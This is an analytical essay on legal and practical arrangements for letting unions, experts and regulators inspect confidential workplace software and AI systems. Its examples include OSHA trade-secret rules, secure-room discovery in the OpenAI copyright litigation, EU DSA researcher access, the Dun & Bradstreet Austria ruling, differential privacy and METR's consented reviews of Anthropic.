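American workplace safety law requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential and limits who else can see them. At the start of an OSHA inspection, the employer can identify areas that might reveal a trade secret. Unless the inspector has a clear reason to doubt this, OSHA must label photographs and samples from those areas as confidential, according to OMB.report's *29 CFR 1903.9 Trade Secrets*. The statute, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970* (2025), lets OSHA share the information only with others who enforce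 the Act, or when it is relevant to a legal proceeding. An official who leaks it can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year.

Those penalties do not apply to the workers' representative. Instead, under the text FindLaw reproduces, the employer can require that the representative in an area with trade secrets be someone who works there or whom the employer allows in. If nobody qualifies, the inspector must consult a reasonable number of the area's workers.

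This arrangement suits a chemical process better than software. Employees who work beside a vat already know a good deal about it, but warehouse staff cannot see inside the program that schedules them. If an employer could declare the program a trade-secret area, it could exclude the only person able to analyse it.

Under the model safety law that most Australian states follow, a union official with an entry permit may generally use what they learn only for the inquiry or to get the breach fixed. One exception allows disclosures needed to prevent a serious risk to someone's health or safety. An official could therefore tell pickers that a target was likely to injure them, but could not pass the employer's wage plans to the union's negotiators.

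None of these countries appears to publish a count of leaks, and a leak is hard to trace when 15 people have read the same document. German councils have worked under their current secrecy duty since 1972, which suggests that leaks are rare enough for the system to work. That is weak evidence, but employers who predict constant leaks have not produced any better.

### A secure room under a court's control

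Copyright lawsuits against OpenAI show how people can inspect a system when its owner does not trust them. Authors and newspapers sued the company for training its models on their work, and needed to search the training data to prove it. In 2024 a federal magistrate judge in California adopted an inspection protocol that both sides had agreed to. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that lawyers would inspect the data in a secure room, on a computer isolated from the internet and other networks. The room was at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, and Futurism reported that the company had never let outsiders view its training data before. According to TechStory, inspectors could take notes but could not copy any of the data into them.

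For source code, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025) gives a detailed procedure, which the authors, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed:

1. The side that wants to inspect chooses up to three outside experts and checks whether they have ties to the owner or its competitors. It gives five business days' notice of the first visit and names everyone who will attend.
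2. The owner puts searchable code on a computer with no network connection, at its own offices, its lawyers' offices or another agreed place. Visitors leave phones and cameras outside. They may type notes but not copy a line of code. The owner may watch from outside the room, but only to check for unauthorised copying.
3. Visitors can ask for a reasonable number of printouts, with no more than 50 consecutive pages. The owner can object. Otherwise it supplies three paper copies, which the recipients must keep locked away.
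4. Within 60 days of the end of the case, the recipients return or destroy the material, though lawyers may keep archive copies of their own work. Anyone who deliberately breaks the rules risks punishment for contempt of court.

The authors who brought the case cannot see the code. Only their outside lawyers and the approved experts can.

The rules on experts would be difficult for a union because many people who know enough to inspect scheduling software have probably worked for a company that sells it. The order treats any company that develops AI to sell or offer to the public as a direct competitor, and an expert who has ever advised such a company fails the check. The lawyers must then identify the expert and explain the problem, and the owner has ten days to ask the court to intervene.

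Coverage of the OpenAI cases describes delays and disputes rather than leaks. eDiscovery Today (2024) reported that in November 2024 OpenAI engineers accidentally erased search results stored on one machine, after lawyers and experts for The New York Times and the Daily News had spent more than 150 hours searching the training data. OpenAI recovered most of the data but not the original folder structure and file names, and blamed a change that the publishers had requested. Inspectors who may work only on the owner's machine depend on the owner to preserve their results. A neutral third party could keep an encrypted backup.

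The newspapers later accused OpenAI of misleading the court for two years about whether it could search its training data and chat logs for Daily News articles. They asked for financial penalties, according to The New York Times (2026), one of the plaintiffs. This is one side's allegation, but it shows that inspecting material in a locked room, while it prevents leaks, doesn't ensure that the owner has provided everything relevant.

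The same litigation also affected ChatGPT users who were not party to it. In May 2025 the New York court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. According to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025), the court's orders reflect a growing tension between transparency and privacy. That October, the two sides agreed to end the ongoing duty, with some conditions, in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). The court still ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million existing chats with identifying details removed, and in March 2026 it ordered the company to produce 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary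 in IP Suit* (2026).

Requiring employers to preserve an AI system's records permanently would also conflict with workers' privacy, because employers would keep a history of every worker's lateness and sick days. Legislators could limit this by setting how long employers keep the records and requiring them to replace names with codes, with the regulator holding the key.

Secure rooms have given outsiders access that OpenAI had never granted before, apparently without a leak, but inspections in them have been slow and expensive. The newspapers spent 150 hours just beginning their search, which is about four weeks' work for one full-time expert.

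### Researchers approved by a regulator

Under European law, neither side chooses the inspector. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU to give approved researchers data for studying risks to society, such as the spread of illegal content. In July 2025, the European Commission adopted a delegated act, a supplementary regulation that sets out the procedure.

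Researchers must first consider whether public data would be enough, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. If it would not, they apply to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. They must belong to an independent scientific institution and have no commercial ties, according to *The European Commission has adopted a delegated act on access to data* (2025), from the Polish regulator, UKE. They must also show that they need the data and can protect it. If the coordinator approves, it sets the technical, legal and organisational terms on which the platform supplies the data, Agence Europe reported.

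The platform has 15 days to object that disclosure would seriously weaken its security or expose trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest another way to meet the request. The public does not see the data, but the researchers who do must publish their results free of charge. This duty to publish makes the arrangement better for the public than the secure room.

The procedure has been slow so far. Coordinators were due to start assessing applications on 29 October 2025, according to Medienrat (2025), a Belgian media regulator. By 19 May 2026, they had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). It is therefore too early to know whether the safeguards prevent leaks.

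Platforms may also dispute what they have to supply. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the Act nor the delegated act defines "data", and argues that platforms interpret it narrowly to mean anonymised totals and ready-made datasets. An employer could do the same by offering monthly averages when an inspector needs records of individual decisions. A law on AI inspections should name the records it covers.

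The Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large services in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). It classified ChatGPT as a search engine because the Act has no category for very large AI services, according to Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. The extra duties begin four months after designation, so researchers could not have used Article 40 to study ChatGPT before December 2026.

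A union or claimants' group cannot apply because it is not a scientific institution, and Article 40 does not cover an employer's scheduling software. If legislators adapted the model for workplaces, they would need to approve analysts in advance, because workers with an unsafe pace target cannot wait seven months for someone to check an academic's credentials.

### An intermediary who examines the secret

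An independent person can also examine the material and pass on only what the affected people need. The EU's highest court required something similar in the case of the woman refused a phone contract. The credit-scoring firm, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian court found in October 2019 that the firm had not properly explained how it scored a woman's credit. The decision became final, but the city authority responsible for enforcing it ruled that the firm had done enough, even though it had disclosed nothing more. The woman went to court again. There were clear signs that the firm's information was wrong, because it suggested her credit was very good.

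An expert appointed by the Vienna court concluded that the woman who had been scored needed her own data, the formula, the value the firm had given her for each factor, and the range of data that received each value. In the expert's view, the firm should also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. These disclosures could expose other people's personal data as well as the firm's trade secrets.

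The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that a company in this position must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court, not the company, then weighs the competing interests and decides whether the person may see all, part or none of it. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

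More than five years passed between the Austrian decision and this ruling, and the case then had to return to Vienna. Mondaq expects more questions about when and how companies should consult the authorities, and more work for the authorities. A company that wanted to delay could call everything secret and wait for the regulator to read it. A deadline, and a charge for unfounded claims of secrecy, would discourage this.

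The ruling concerns an individual's access to information, but the same method could work for a group. A union would submit written questions to an independent expert, who would answer them after examining the logs or code. In the 1979 aptitude-test case, the American employer similarly agreed to show the test to a psychologist of the union's choice.

Totals for a group can still reveal an individual. Suppose the expert reports that a depot's 30 pickers had 41 cancelled shifts, and later that the 29 without a disability had 35. Everybody now knows that the remaining picker had six. To prevent this, the expert could add a small random number to each total, a method called differential privacy:

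reported total = true total + a random number from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy and less accuracy. If each worker can change the total by at most one and ε is 0.5, including or leaving out any one person changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most about 1.65. The random number has a standard deviation of √2 ÷ 0.5, or about 2.8. In the earlier example, with one shift from each of 1,030 older workers, it would typically move the cancellation rate by about 0.3 percentage points, which hardly matters when the union is looking for a difference of four points. Among 30 workers, it would move the rate by about nine points and make the answer useless. Each further question about the same people weakens the protection, so the expert would have to limit the number of questions.

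### What a silent expert cannot tell workers

Secrecy does the most harm when the expert is allowed to report only a conclusion. If the expert reports that a pace target is unsafe, workers know that they should complain but not what to ask for. If the expert can add that the software allows 25 seconds for each item and ignores walking time, workers can check this with a stopwatch and propose a better figure. However, the employer may regard the 25-second figure as a trade secret.

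Disclosing only the verdict of an inspection also requires an accepted standard for reaching it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards for advanced AI through opaque judgement, since there are no settled methods for measuring the most serious risks. The argument applies to workplace software too, because its legal standards are also unsettled. Two honest experts could examine the same logs and reach different verdicts, and workers who heard only one of them would have no way to judge it.

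Legislators could prevent many disputes over confidentiality by listing what an expert may always disclose. The list might include the targets people work to, the kinds of information that affect their scores, error rates, differences between groups, and any gaps in the records. The code and other people's data could stay secret. The expert and the employer would still argue about borderline cases, but the expert would not need permission to disclose the basic facts.

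### Access by consent

Developers of the most advanced AI systems have mostly chosen their own examiners and agreed the terms with them. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit METR, estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

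Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

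Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but cannot check METR's reasoning. This matters because the result depends heavily on judgement. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but Lorica notes that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks.

Consent did not stop METR from disagreeing with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

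Not all reviews have been redacted so heavily. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but it removed nothing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said the company was starting to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. It explained that Anthropic could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

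These examiners have seen more of an advanced developer's internal evidence than any law currently entitles a union to see, and without having to sue. But the developer chose them and could refuse their next request. Anthropic has said publicly that it wants outside scrutiny, whereas an employer that suspects its pace targets are injuring people has good reason not to invite inspectors. A legal right to inspect could still borrow METR's rule on redactions. If inspectors may always say that the owner withheld something, and whether it affected their conclusions, the owner at least cannot withhold evidence secretly.

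### Matching the safeguard to the material

No single arrangement suits everything from a settings page to a model's weights.

| Material | Main risk | Suitable arrangement | What affected people learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices, settings and targets | Some commercial sensitivity | Representative sees them directly, for safety purposes only | Whatever affects them |
| One deployer's decision logs | Personal data | Representative's analyst works on coded records without taking a copy | Their own records and group totals |
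| Logs from many deployers | Personal data on a large scale | Approved researchers, on terms a regulator sets | Published findings |
| Black-box tests | Imitation; ways round safeguards | Test copy with a limit on queries | Results, except methods of attack |
| Developer's evaluation results | Commercial secrets; attack methods | Analyst under a duty of secrecy | Known faults and error rates |
| Source code and training data | Commercial secrets; attack methods; personal data | Independent expert in a secure room | Answers to their questions |
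| Weights and internals | Theft of the model | Independent expert on the developer's own machines | Answers to their questions |

Most workplace inspections could be done without a secure room, using only settings, logs and tests. An employer could not reasonably refuse to show a pace target just because the source code is valuable. The personal data in logs needs more care, but the employer's managers already read it, and replacing names with codes takes little work.

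If the inspector needs the code, the developer could keep one secure room or locked-down computer for all inspections requested by its customers' workers, which would spread the cost over hundreds of workplaces. An authority should settle disputes about secrecy within a fixed number of days. The owner should have to deposit the disputed file with the authority on the first day, before anyone can alter or lose it.
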